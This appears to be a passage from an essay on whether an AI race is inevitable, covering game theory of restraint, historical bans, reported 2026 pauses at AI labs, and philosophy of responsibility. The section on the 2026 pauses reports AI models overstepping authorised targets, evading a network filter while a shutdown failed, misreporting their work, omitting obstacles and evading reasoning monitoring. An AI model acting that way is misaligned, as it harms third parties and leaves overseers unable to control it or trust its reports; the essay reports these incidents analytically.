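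Dafoe's mechanism explains why competitors might adopt a dangerous technology, but the result need not be good for them. Competition favors whatever gives an advantage over rivals, and it removes mistakes only after someone has made them. If a race to build AI ended in a disaster for everyone, no society that had been more cautious would be left to take over.

### The race as a game

A simple game shows when competition prevents restraint. Two developers, A and B, each choose whether to hold back or race to build more powerful AI. In the table, higher numbers are better, and A's payoff comes first.

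| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by holding back and 2 by racing. A does better by racing either way, and so does B. So they both race and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back doesn't solve it, because each developer gains by breaking the promise.

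Now suppose AI is dangerous enough to its own developer that racing alone is worth only 2.5. If B holds back, A does better by holding back too, since 3 is more than 2.5. But if B races, A still does better by racing, since 2 is more than 1. Mutual restraint and a race are now both stable, so the outcome depends on what each developer expects the other to do.

Let p be the probability, in A's view, that B will hold back. A's two options are then worth:

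holding back = 3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p

racing = 2.5p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 0.5p

Holding back is the better choice for a developer only if the other is more than two-thirds likely to hold back too. If each thinks the other is 60 per cent likely to do so, both will race, even though both would prefer that neither did.

Talk of inevitability matters in this second game because A will race if someone persuades it that B is certain to, which gives B a good reason to race as well. In the first game, A races whatever it believes about B. More rivals make restraint harder. If A had five rivals who decided independently, and a single racer would spoil the agreement, A would need to be about 92 per cent sure that each rival would hold back before doing so itself.

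Checks can make restraint stable even when the payoff for racing alone is still 4. Suppose each developer has a 60 per cent chance of catching the other in time to join the race, in which case both get 2. Racing in secret against a rival that is holding back is then worth 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 2, or 2.8, which is less than the 3 from mutual restraint. The developers still need some trust at the start, because a check can fail.

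A government with authority over both developers could do more. If it imposed a fine worth 1.5 for racing, a developer would get 2.5 from racing alone and 0.5 if both raced. Each developer would then do better by holding back, whatever the other did.

### Which game AI developers are playing

The value of racing alone depends on how long a lead lasts. If rivals can copy a new model within months, being first brings only a small advantage. But if AI could improve quickly through software alone, a lead of a few months might grow too large for rivals to close. Evidence for an intelligence explosion therefore makes both the prize and the danger look bigger.

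A developer that expects others to bear most of the damage also has less reason to hold back than one that expects to suffer itself. The break-in by OpenAI's agents, for example, hit another company, Hugging Face. Human extinction would harm every developer, including any that had held back, so one developer's caution would protect it very little unless the others were cautious too.

The developers act on their own estimates of the danger, which may be wrong. If A thinks a lone racer would probably lose control of its AI and B thinks the risk is negligible, B will race. That gives A a reason to race too, even though A is right about the danger. Evidence could move them from the first game to the second only if it persuaded both.

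Even then, states would need a way to check each other. Large data centres and chip factories are hard to hide, but new algorithms aren't. METR's inspection of Anthropic showed that outsiders can learn a lot about a developer that cooperates, but not that one state could check another that wanted to hide its work. The inspection also took eleven weeks, which might be too long if an intelligence explosion happened within months.

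A government could make racing unprofitable for all the companies under it, so a race among them continues partly because the government has chosen not to. No authority can reliably do the same to rival states such as the United States and China. A race between those two would be inevitable in the competitive sense if a lead were worth a great deal, if either government doubted the danger, or if cheating were easy to hide for long enough to win. If both governments feared the same danger and could detect a race in time to respond, they could choose to hold back.

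## Technologies that people have slowed or stopped

People have often held back from technologies that promised money, power or better health. Katja Grace argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that this happens much more often than technologists assume. She was answering people who feared AI but thought trying to slow it would be futile or extreme.

### Grace's argument

Grace lists technologies that she thinks people have developed or adopted much more slowly than they could have, because of worries about safety or ethics. They include nuclear energy, fracking, genetically modified food, human cloning and geoengineering (deliberately cooling the climate). Some of this caution was very harmful. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

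Countries with different cultures have often settled on similar rules without a treaty. For example, hardly any have pursued genetic changes to future children, although Grace thinks such changes would make a country more competitive. This is some evidence that competition does not quickly force every society to adopt whatever is useful.

She also argues that economic pressure is weaker than people think. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, while bacterial infections were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. The delay shows that a hugely valuable technology can go undeveloped for a decade, though it isn't a case of restraint, because nobody had decided to hold penicillin back.

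Grace says that slowing AI could mean reducing the pace of all AI research, moving people and money to safer kinds, or halting one kind until there is good evidence that it is safe. She complains that people treat a temporary delay as no delay at all. She also argues that if advanced AI would probably kill whoever built it, good information might be enough to stop them, just as nobody needs a treaty against eating sand. But she concedes that few people are that pessimistic.

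### How AI Impacts counts cases

Grace's list is a set of guesses from one essay, but AI Impacts, the research group that published it, has since collected cases more carefully. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* counts a case when someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would not directly affect them. This excludes useless inventions and technologies that people avoided for fear of hurting themselves.

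AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* puts the value of geoengineering at between $1 trillion and $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century, though the value of something nobody has built is hard to estimate. A country that paid to cool the planet would share the benefit with every other country, so its own incentive is much smaller than the total value. According to Korzekwa's *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger studied three subjects in detail for the group: geoengineering, nuclear power, and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine.

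The project collects cases in which people held back from a technology, so it can show that restraint happens but not how often it works. To measure that, researchers would need a list of every serious attempt at restraint, including those that failed. The project could also miss cases, because a technology abandoned at an early stage leaves few records, and it could include false ones, because a secret programme looks like restraint until someone exposes it.

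### Six attempts at restraint

The cases in the table include failures as well as bans that held.

| Technology | Reason to go ahead | Who decided | How anyone could check | How long restraint held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA (joining genes from different species) | New biology and medicines | Leading researchers, then the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) | Published papers; the NIH could withdraw grants | About seven months, followed by safety rules |
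| Biological weapons | Cheap mass killing | President Nixon in 1969, then governments through a treaty of 1972 | No inspections | In the United States, since 1969; in the Soviet Union, never |
| Cloned or gene-edited babies | Treating infertility and preventing disease | Legislatures and medical regulators | Ethics committees and clinic licences | Cloning: since 1997, as far as anyone knows. Editing: until 2018 |
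| Supersonic passenger flight | Much shorter journeys | US Congress and aviation regulators, then airlines | People on the ground hear the boom | US ban over land from 1973; President Trump ordered its repeal in 2025 |
| Nuclear power | Electricity without coal or imported oil | Governments, regulators, voters and power companies | Licences and inspections | Germany closed its last reactors in 2023; France carried on |
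| Blinding lasers | Disabling enemy soldiers | Governments, through a treaty of 1995 | No inspections, though eye injuries would reveal wide use | No known large-scale use since 1995 |

The moratorium on recombinant DNA briefly delayed research, and its lasting effect was to redirect the work toward safer methods. In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new genes for resistance to antibiotics. As far as anyone knows, they did. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to restart most of the work, with stricter precautions for more dangerous experiments. For some experiments, researchers had to use bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. By 1978 scientists had made human insulin in bacteria.

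Competition soon tested these rules. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing others to copy the rat insulin gene, used carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. The moratorium had meant a delay of a few months, but following the rules afterwards could mean losing a race for a discovery.

Blinding lasers are another case of redirection. A treaty bans the use and transfer of lasers designed to blind people permanently, but armies may still use lasers to damage sensors or dazzle people temporarily. Armies gave up little, because a soldier close enough to aim a laser at someone's eyes can usually shoot instead.

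It is hard to tell how far restraint, rather than cost, limited supersonic passenger jets and nuclear power. Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, and the ban on supersonic flight over the United States kept it off many profitable routes. But it also burned so much fuel that airlines might have stopped flying it anyway. Fear of accidents held back nuclear power, but rising construction costs had discouraged many American buyers even before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Germany could close its reactors because it had other sources of power.

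Human cloning is the clearest case of a technology that has stayed abandoned. Nobody has credibly reported a cloned baby since scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997. Gene editing is less reassuring, because in November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls as embryos. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. That may have discouraged imitators, but the authorities acted only after the girls were born, which would be too late with a technology where one violation could cause a catastrophe.

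The United States permanently gave up biological weapons, partly because it had nuclear weapons and didn't want poorer countries to acquire a cheap substitute. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning them and then secretly expanded its own programme, which employed tens of thousands of people, many at institutes that appeared to make medicines and vaccines. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992. For most of the two decades after the treaty, a survey of resisted technologies could have mistakenly listed biological weapons as a success.

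These cases refute the claim that people always build what is useful and possible. They are weaker evidence against the argument by Barnett and colleagues, which concerns technologies that offer a large, quick advantage and have no substitute. None of the six clearly fit that description. Biological weapons came closest, at least for a state planning a large war, and one of the two superpowers secretly broke the ban on them.

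### Which conditions AI meets

A technology is easier to restrain when few people can make it. Only a handful of companies can train frontier AI models, and they depend on a few suppliers of advanced chips. In this respect AI resembles Concorde more than gene editing, which a small laboratory can do. But as algorithms improve, more people will be able to train a given model. If algorithmic efficiency keeps tripling every year, a model that takes 27,000 chips to train today would take 1,000 in three years. A limit on computing power would have to become stricter over time to keep people from training the same model.

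A technology is also easier to slow or stop when outsiders can see what is going on. Nobody could fly a fleet of supersonic airliners in secret. A large data centre is visible too, but from outside, training a dangerous model looks the same as running a harmless one. The Soviet institutes similarly hid their work in laboratories that a civilian industry would have needed anyway. For AI, inspecting how companies use their chips would reduce this problem.

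Several of these bans were easier because the technologies had little military value, but AI has more. OpenAI classes its latest models as a critical cyber security risk, and governments want the same hacking abilities for spying and defence. Nuclear weapons are a better comparison. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, yet only nine have them now. Governments limited their spread with international inspections, control of scarce materials and alliances that protected countries without a bomb. But the countries that already had the weapons mostly kept them. This record suggests that it would be easier to stop dangerous AI from spreading than to persuade the leading states to give it up.

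Most scientists stayed away from cloning babies because they shared a revulsion at it, and partly because the forbidden act was easy to recognise. Many people fear losing control of AI, but they also use it at work, and an experiment that makes AI dangerous may look like ordinary programming. A serious accident could change public opinion quickly, as accidents did with nuclear power.

### The pauses of 2026

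Before any of the pauses of 2026, Anthropic weakened its own commitment to pause. Since 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets the safeguards its models need, had committed the company to stop training if its models became more capable than those safeguards could handle. A new version took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. That same month, its competitor OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, which its system card treats as OpenAI's first model with a high level of cyber capability.

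OpenAI's first pause followed the break-in at Hugging Face. On 20 July it shut down the service that ran code during training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and earns rewards for good results. The pause covered only its latest models intended for release. The largest planned training run stayed on hold longer, until 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026). Smaller training runs and evaluations continued meanwhile, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

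OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models further after 7 August, when it decided that they might have critical cyber capabilities. Help Net Security reports that in the following week, computing power for Astra-class models fell by about 59 per cent, while computing power for other models rose by about 17 per cent, offsetting most of the fall. If "most" means more than half, total use dropped by less than 11 per cent. OpenAI mainly shifted computing power to other models, and much of that work could still have helped it to compete.

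OpenAI's rivals did not wait, and xAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, as 9to5Mac reported in *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6* (2026). OpenAI announced Astra's release on 3 September, about two weeks after disclosing the pause. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as the company's most aligned, meaning the one that best follows its users' intentions. In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, Astra never went beyond its authorised target, whereas the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time.

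Anthropic paused some of its work after reviewing its own tests. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reports that Anthropic found three incidents in 141,006 cyber security runs, in which Claude models reached the live systems of three organisations. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with an outside testing company, which had left test systems connected to the internet. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. It still released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, a day after that post and two days before Astra.

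In its next, broader pause, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models for 11 days. This followed an incident on 20 September, when a model in training got around a network filter and consulted an outside chatbot while trying to identify someone mentioned in a blog. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) says the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. But an automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours.

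During those 11 days, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, according to Reuters' *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) and 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (2026).

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but didn't announce it until 23 October. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the company now trains its most advanced models without internet access and will do so until it considers its safeguards adequate. Its own test agents had found weaknesses in almost every service that still gave models limited access. As after Asilomar, dangerous work resumed under stricter containment. But the biologists' rules eventually covered a whole field and had a funding agency's backing, whereas OpenAI wrote its own rules and judged whether it had met them.

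Outsiders could check only part of this. METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

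### The shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Kapoor (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Release After Safety Concerns*, reports that in tests the model could act beyond its instructions and give inaccurate accounts of its work. Its predecessor had scored perfectly on staying within its authorised target, but that score did little to predict Astra's behaviour.

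The gap lasted nearly two months. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) says OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, days before Anthropic was due to go public. METR's October inspection found no sign that Anthropic was slowing down.

It isn't clear that the delay fixed the problem. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model performs about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but is more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reports on its work. In some tests it is also better at evading monitoring of its reasoning. It may still be an improvement on the shelved model, GPT-6.1, which OpenAI did not include in the comparison. The new model is the first OpenAI has released that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

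OpenAI's decision to shelve the model may not count as resisting a temptation under AI Impacts' definition. A model that oversteps its instructions and misreports what it did is a poor product, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to wait. A better test would be a model that customers loved but that endangered other people.

### How much a short pause can show

The pauses show that a leading developer can interrupt its most important work within days and survive commercially. OpenAI says its new security requirements caused great cost and delays to its research, yet in November it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. This is evidence against the view that competition makes it impossible for a company to stop even briefly.

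But two weeks is a very small sacrifice. Suppose the length of the tasks a developer's AI can complete doubles every four months. After a complete two-week stop, those tasks would be about 8 per cent shorter than they would otherwise have been, a difference rivals might not notice. After a year's stop, they would be one-eighth as long as they would otherwise have been, and no frontier developer has tried anything like that. The pauses are therefore weak evidence of whether a company would hold back for long enough to lose its place.

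These pauses also can't show whether rivals would stop together. Some of the interruptions at OpenAI and Anthropic may have overlapped in August, but each company was responding to its own incidents, and neither made its pause conditional on the other's. No pause lasted as long as a major training run can take. If every frontier developer stopped for longer than that and outsiders could confirm it, the case for collective restraint would be much stronger.

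Anthropic's new policy makes such a pause less likely. According to thezvi, the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI were nearly tied on Epoch's capabilities index in November. A company that will pause only when it is well ahead has no obligation to pause in a close race. If both companies followed that rule, neither would have to stop, even if both thought the next model was too dangerous to build.

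## What makes someone responsible for a technology's outcomes

A company might justify building a dangerous AI model by predicting that a rival would build it anyway. Whether this excuses the company depends on what it is supposed to be responsible for, and in what sense.

### Four senses of responsibility

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart showed how ambiguous the word is with a story about a sea captain who got drunk every night and lost his ship and the people on it. Karin Boxer retells it in a chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*. The captain always said that winter storms were responsible, but courts found him guilty of negligence and held him legally responsible for the loss of life and property. Four senses in the story matter for technology:

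- **Cause.** The captain's conduct led to the wreck. A storm can be responsible in this sense too.
- **Blame.** He deserves moral criticism for the deaths.
- **Role.** As captain, he had a duty to keep his passengers and crew safe, even before anything went wrong.
- **Liability to pay.** A court can make him compensate the victims' families.

Hart himself treated moral blame and legal liability as two kinds of a single sense of responsibility. He used a separate sense for the mental capacity a person needs to be answerable at all. The captain's doctors thought the captain had this capacity.

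One sense of responsibility can apply without the others. A shipowner might have to pay for a wreck even though she chose the captain carefully. A captain who sleeps through his watch on a calm night fails in his role without causing harm. Similarly, a company could owe compensation for damage its AI caused even if the company did nothing wrong, and a regulator could deserve blame for ignoring a danger that never led to an accident.

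### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually treat control and knowledge as the two conditions for blame. *Responsibility without consciousness* (Lacey, 2015) traces them at least to Aristotle: people are responsible for their actions only if they can grasp what matters to the decision and direct their own behaviour. A driver whose brakes fail without warning lacks control, and a nurse who gives a patient a mislabelled drug lacks knowledge.

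Rapid change makes both conditions harder to meet. If an AI system could improve greatly over a weekend, its developer might have no chance to step in. But losing control rarely excuses someone who chose to give it up. Hart's captain may have been too drunk to steer, but he could have stayed sober. A developer that starts a process it knows it can't stop is in a similar position. The faster people expect the change to be, the more their responsibility depends on the decision to begin.

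Ignorance excuses people only if they couldn't reasonably have known better. Greenberg explains in *What Does It Say About Me?* that Hart based responsibility for negligence on people's capacities, so people can be to blame for overlooking a danger they were able to notice. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014), the political theorist Dennis Thompson applies a similar standard to organisations. He argues that an executive can be responsible without foreseeing which drilling team will skip which safety procedure, because such lapses are common enough that any competent manager should take precautions against them.

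The career of the chemist Thomas Midgley shows the difference between causing harm and being to blame for it. In 1928 he and his colleagues developed CFCs to replace the poisonous gases then used in refrigerators. Scientists didn't discover until 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, so Midgley helped to cause the damage but wasn't to blame for it. Companies that resisted restrictions after 1974 had a much weaker excuse. Midgley also promoted lead in petrol, even after workers making the additive had died, and he couldn't claim not to know that lead was poisonous.

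AI developers can't claim complete ignorance either. Anyone who accepts Vinge's claim that nobody can foresee what follows superintelligence also knows that creating it would expose everyone to unknown risks. Not knowing which disaster will happen doesn't excuse a developer for ignoring the chance of one. Ignorance would be a good excuse only for a kind of harm that nobody had reason to suspect, even after a serious search.

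People therefore often have to choose knowing only how likely each outcome is. Parfit (1988), in *What We Together Do*, imagines a flood threatening ten miners who are equally likely to be in shaft A or shaft B. Closing the first gate saves all ten if they are in shaft A and none if they are in shaft B. Closing the second does the reverse. Closing the third saves nine wherever they are. Closing the third gate is clearly the right choice, even though closing one of the others would certainly save one more life.

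Parfit concludes that blame should depend on what people had reason to believe when they acted. By that standard, a developer can still be to blame for a reckless gamble that succeeds, and may have done nothing wrong by delaying a model that later proves harmless.

### The problem of many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), Thompson argued that when many officials contribute to a policy in different ways, it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. The same difficulty arises with an AI model, which is the work of researchers, managers, investors, chip suppliers and many others.

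In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) think writers have been too quick to conclude that individual responsibility disappears when several people contribute to an outcome. There may instead be "fragmented responsibility", their term for cases in which people are responsible for different features of the outcome. For example, one engineer might be responsible for a faulty filter and a manager for cutting short the tests that would have found it. A "responsibility void", in which nobody is responsible for the outcome, would be more troubling.

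The philosopher Philip Pettit claims to have found a responsibility void, in which an organisation is responsible but none of its members are. In the invented example below, a company releases a model only if the model passes its safety tests, the monitoring works and the emergency plan is ready.

| Executive | Model passes its tests? | Monitoring works? | Emergency plan is ready? | Would release the model? |
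|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the executives vote on each condition separately, the company releases a model that all three think it should hold back. But this doesn't clear them of responsibility, because any executive who saw the votes could object to the result, and somebody chose the voting procedure.

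The main answers to the problem of many hands are to hold the person in charge responsible, to share responsibility among everyone who took part, or to hold the organisation itself responsible. Each has a weakness:

- **The person in charge.** Everyone can know in advance who must answer. But Thompson observes that political leaders who publicly "take responsibility" typically suffer few consequences, and that the search for others at fault often stops there.
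- **Everyone who took part.** This recognises that small contributions matter. But Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* asks how a group can share the blame without injustice to members who didn't directly cause the harm. A junior engineer doesn't deserve the same blame as a chief executive who overruled her.
- **The organisation.** A company can pay compensation and change its practices more easily than an employee can. Thompson accepts this but objects to blaming only the organisation. A fine also hurts employees who did nothing wrong, and individuals still have to carry out the reforms.

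Thompson proposes investigating who made which mistakes and which faults in the organisation contributed, then giving named overseers the job of correcting those faults. If the overseers fail, people will know whom to blame next time. He criticises the commission on the September 2001 terrorist attacks for refusing to assign individual blame. Its report found a general "failure of imagination", which gave reformers little idea of whose jobs to redesign. The commission on the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill was more specific and traced the explosion to a series of identifiable mistakes.

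Thompson admits that everyone's blame may add up to far less than the harm. This is a good reason to assign roles before an AI disaster instead of relying on an inquiry afterwards, especially since an inquiry would be impossible if the disaster caused human extinction.

### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

The replaceability argument is the excuse that one's own part makes no difference because someone else would do the same thing. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined it in a 1975 essay, published in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003). His main example is a scientist who is offered a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist thinks his country shouldn't do this work, but knows that someone else will take the job if he refuses. Most people would reject the same excuse from a hired killer, but Glover thinks it is hard to rebut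 for anyone who judges acts mainly by their consequences.

Asking "What if everyone did that?" doesn't settle the matter. The scientist can reply that if everyone in exactly his position took the job, the result would be the same as if they had all refused, because someone else would have taken each job.

Glover thinks it more promising to look at the side effects of refusing. A scientist who refuses weapons work can look for useful research, which a less public-spirited candidate might not do. His refusal may make weapons work slightly less respectable, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Small effects can also spiral, as when people lose confidence in a currency because others have stopped buying it. Refusals by AI researchers might spread similarly, though it is hard to predict when a spiral will start.

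Side effects aren't always a reason to refuse. Glover concedes that an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might do more good by accepting. Some people would refuse anyway, following what Glover calls the Solzhenitsyn principle: evil may come into the world, but not through me. He objects that they may avoid taking part in evil but leave others worse off. He adds that people can admire a refusal and still think it was the wrong decision.

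This objection is strong if only consequences matter. But if what a person does also matters, someone asked to run a gas chamber has a powerful reason to refuse, even if someone else would do it.

Fairness may be another reason. Glover thinks fairness matters when leaving work to others makes their task harder, as when one person stops helping to push a car. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) raises the objection that leaving work to others can be unfair even if nobody else has to do more. On that view, a developer that neglects safety research because its rivals will publish theirs treats those rivals unfairly, even though it doesn't add to their work.

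### Small contributions to large harms

People may also say that their part is too small to matter. In another of Glover's examples, a hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people each have a plate of a hundred beans. Each bandit takes one bean from every plate. Nobody would notice the loss of one bean, and the bandits leave "pleased to have done no harm" (quoted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting*, 2013), but the villagers have lost their whole lunch. Glover concludes that if a hundred such acts together cause a noticeable harm, each causes a hundredth of it.

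In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes a thousand torturers who each press a button that makes a thousand victims' pain imperceptibly worse. Together they cause severe pain. He argues that each torturer acts wrongly, even though no victim could notice the effect of any one torturer's action. Shrader-Frechette (1987) agrees that people shouldn't ignore imperceptible effects, but thinks Parfit's main arguments for this are highly questionable.

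Parfit thinks people should measure their contribution by comparing what will happen if they act with what will happen if they don't, rather than by dividing the outcome into equal shares. Suppose four people are enough to rescue a hundred trapped miners, and a fifth could either join them or save ten people elsewhere on his own. If he joins, the ten die, and the four would have saved the miners without him. Yet his equal share would be twenty lives, which makes joining look better. Similarly, a safety researcher may do more good at a company that has hardly any than at one that already has hundreds.

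This comparison seems to support the replaceability argument, but Parfit (1984) shows that people can act wrongly even when none of them individually changes the outcome. Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither shooter made a difference to whether he died, but both clearly acted wrongly. Parfit's explanation is that they harmed him together.

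He withdrew that explanation in his 1988 draft, where he held that people never need to appeal to what they do together. He also pointed out that it would be hard to know whether either shot was enough to kill by itself. A shooter who isn't sure raises the chance that the man dies, and that is enough to make his act wrong. In the same way, two companies that each release a dangerous model can't both be excused by the other's release, since neither could be certain that the other's model would cause the harm by itself.

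Parfit also warns against ignoring tiny chances. Suppose a part in a nuclear reactor has a one-in-a-million chance each day of failing and causing a catastrophe. With a hundred reactors and a thousand such parts in each, a catastrophe would happen about every ten days. An engineer at an AI company might reasonably think that skipping one check is very unlikely to matter, but if everyone thinks so, the company will skip thousands of checks.

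### A developer who would be replaced

As an example with invented numbers, suppose developer A can finish a powerful AI model in 24 months. If A stops, developer B will finish a similar one in 30 months. Medical uses of the model would save 2,000 lives a month, but it might also cause a catastrophe that kills a million people.

| | A builds it | A stops and B is more careful | A stops and B is less careful |
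|---|---|---|---|
| Date of completion | Month 24 | Month 30 | Month 30 |
| Chance of catastrophe | 10 per cent | 7 per cent | 12 per cent |
| Expected deaths from catastrophe | 100,000 | 70,000 | 120,000 |
| Lives lost through delay | 0 | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Total | 100,000 | 82,000 | 132,000 |

Someone builds the model whether or not A stops, but A's decision still matters a great deal. On average, stopping saves 18,000 lives if B is more careful and leads to 32,000 more deaths if B is less careful. In this example, A does better to stop if B's chance of causing a catastrophe is below 8.8 per cent.

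Ownership also matters, because the owner decides who may use the model and who profits from it, and the owner's home country determines whether an independent court could order the model shut down. A might therefore have a reason to continue even if B were more careful, for instance if B worked for a dictator. A could also build the model more slowly, or offer to stop if B also stops.

A is not a neutral judge here, because every developer would like to believe that its rivals are less careful. If A and B both believe this, each will think it has a duty to race the other. The replaceability argument is therefore weakest when a developer relies only on its own opinion of its rivals.

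### What inevitability would excuse

If nobody could prevent a technology, nobody would be to blame for failing to prevent it. But a mayor who can't stop a hurricane can still be to blame for not evacuating the city. In the same way, people who can't prevent powerful AI may still be able to affect when it arrives, how safe it is and who owns it.

An outcome's inevitability does not excuse the people who made it inevitable. A company that persuaded governments not to regulate AI couldn't later defend itself by saying that the lack of regulation had forced it to race. A developer under pressure from competitors may have a partial excuse, like someone who acts under a threat. A government that could restrain all the developers would not have that excuse.

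In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt questioned whether inevitability excuses anyone who acts willingly. He imagined a man who decides for his own reasons to do something, unaware that someone else is ready to force him if he hesitates. The man couldn't have avoided doing it, but he still seems responsible. This conflicts with Hart's view that responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise. If Frankfurt is right, a company that builds a dangerous model for profit can't excuse itself by showing that its rivals would have forced it to build the model anyway.

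Anyone who disclaims blame for a technology's harms because it was inevitable must also give up much of the credit for its benefits. If somebody was bound to develop an AI that cures cancer, the company that did it first deserves credit only for curing people sooner or making the treatment better. The company may still have to pay for any harm, because liability doesn't always depend on blame.

### The responsibility gap

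A different excuse comes from how AI works. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that the usual ways of assigning responsibility fail for machines that learn. Normally the operator is responsible if a machine works as the manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. The manual in effect gives the operator control by describing what the machine will do.

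But a machine that learns while in use can change the rules it follows. Matthias gives the example of a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. Nobody programmed the lift to do this, and its manufacturer couldn't have predicted it. The problem is worse with neural networks, because engineers can't read what a network has learned the way they can read a list of rules. Some systems also have to make mistakes to learn. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible for what they do.

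Critics sometimes dismiss the gap as a false problem, and Matthias partly supports them in a footnote. He accepts that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such a lift without properly warning about its dangers. The same argument applies when a warning isn't enough. The owner of an aggressive dog can't predict whom it will bite, but is to blame for letting it loose near a school. A company that knows its AI behaves unpredictably can likewise be to blame for giving it access to a hospital's computers.

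Many current AI models also stop learning from experience once they are in use, so a company can test the same model its customers will receive. The company still may not know how the model will act in every situation, but it can choose which uses to allow.

Nobody is to blame for the remaining harm, which no one could have foreseen even with proper care. Ordinary accidents can also leave nobody to blame, and societies already use insurance and taxes to spread the cost. A court could also require the company to pay without proof that it was at fault.

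Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that people use "responsibility gap" for at least four separate problems. It may be unclear whom to blame, whether those involved can explain their decisions to one another, whether officials can explain them to the public, and whether engineers feel any duty to prevent harm. Making a company pay solves none of these problems. For example, an official who rejects a benefit claim on an AI's advice may be unable to give the applicant a reason, even if the decision was correct.

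### Whether an AI system could be responsible

An AI system can be responsible for an outcome in the sense of causing it, as a storm can, but it is harder to say whether the system can be blamed. Coeckelbergh and Loh (2020) list the ability to communicate, judgement and autonomy among the abilities people normally expect of a responsible agent. They ask whether people should trust a self-driving car to make decisions, assuming it is autonomous in a relevant sense. Today's AI systems can communicate and work for hours without supervision, but it is much less clear that they understand moral reasons rather than just produce sentences about them.

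Some philosophers argue that a machine can't bear responsibility because it can't suffer, so punishing it would be pointless. Developers can change an AI system's behaviour by retraining it, but this doesn't show that the system was to blame, since people also train dogs without holding them morally responsible. If future AI systems understood moral reasons and could act on them, the case for blaming them would be much stronger.

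A legislature could let an AI system own money, as companies do, and make it liable for harm it causes. But its developer might then give it very little money, leaving victims with almost nothing. Even if an AI system deserved blame, that wouldn't remove its developer's responsibility, just as someone who hires a killer is also to blame for the murder.

### Responsibility for what happens next

The philosopher Hans Jonas thought modern technology meant that people could no longer be judged only for what they had already done. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he argued that people can now harm generations who don't exist yet and so can't make any claim on them. His model was a parent's duty to a newborn, which doesn't depend on the child giving anything back. He asked people to act so that genuine human life on Earth can continue.

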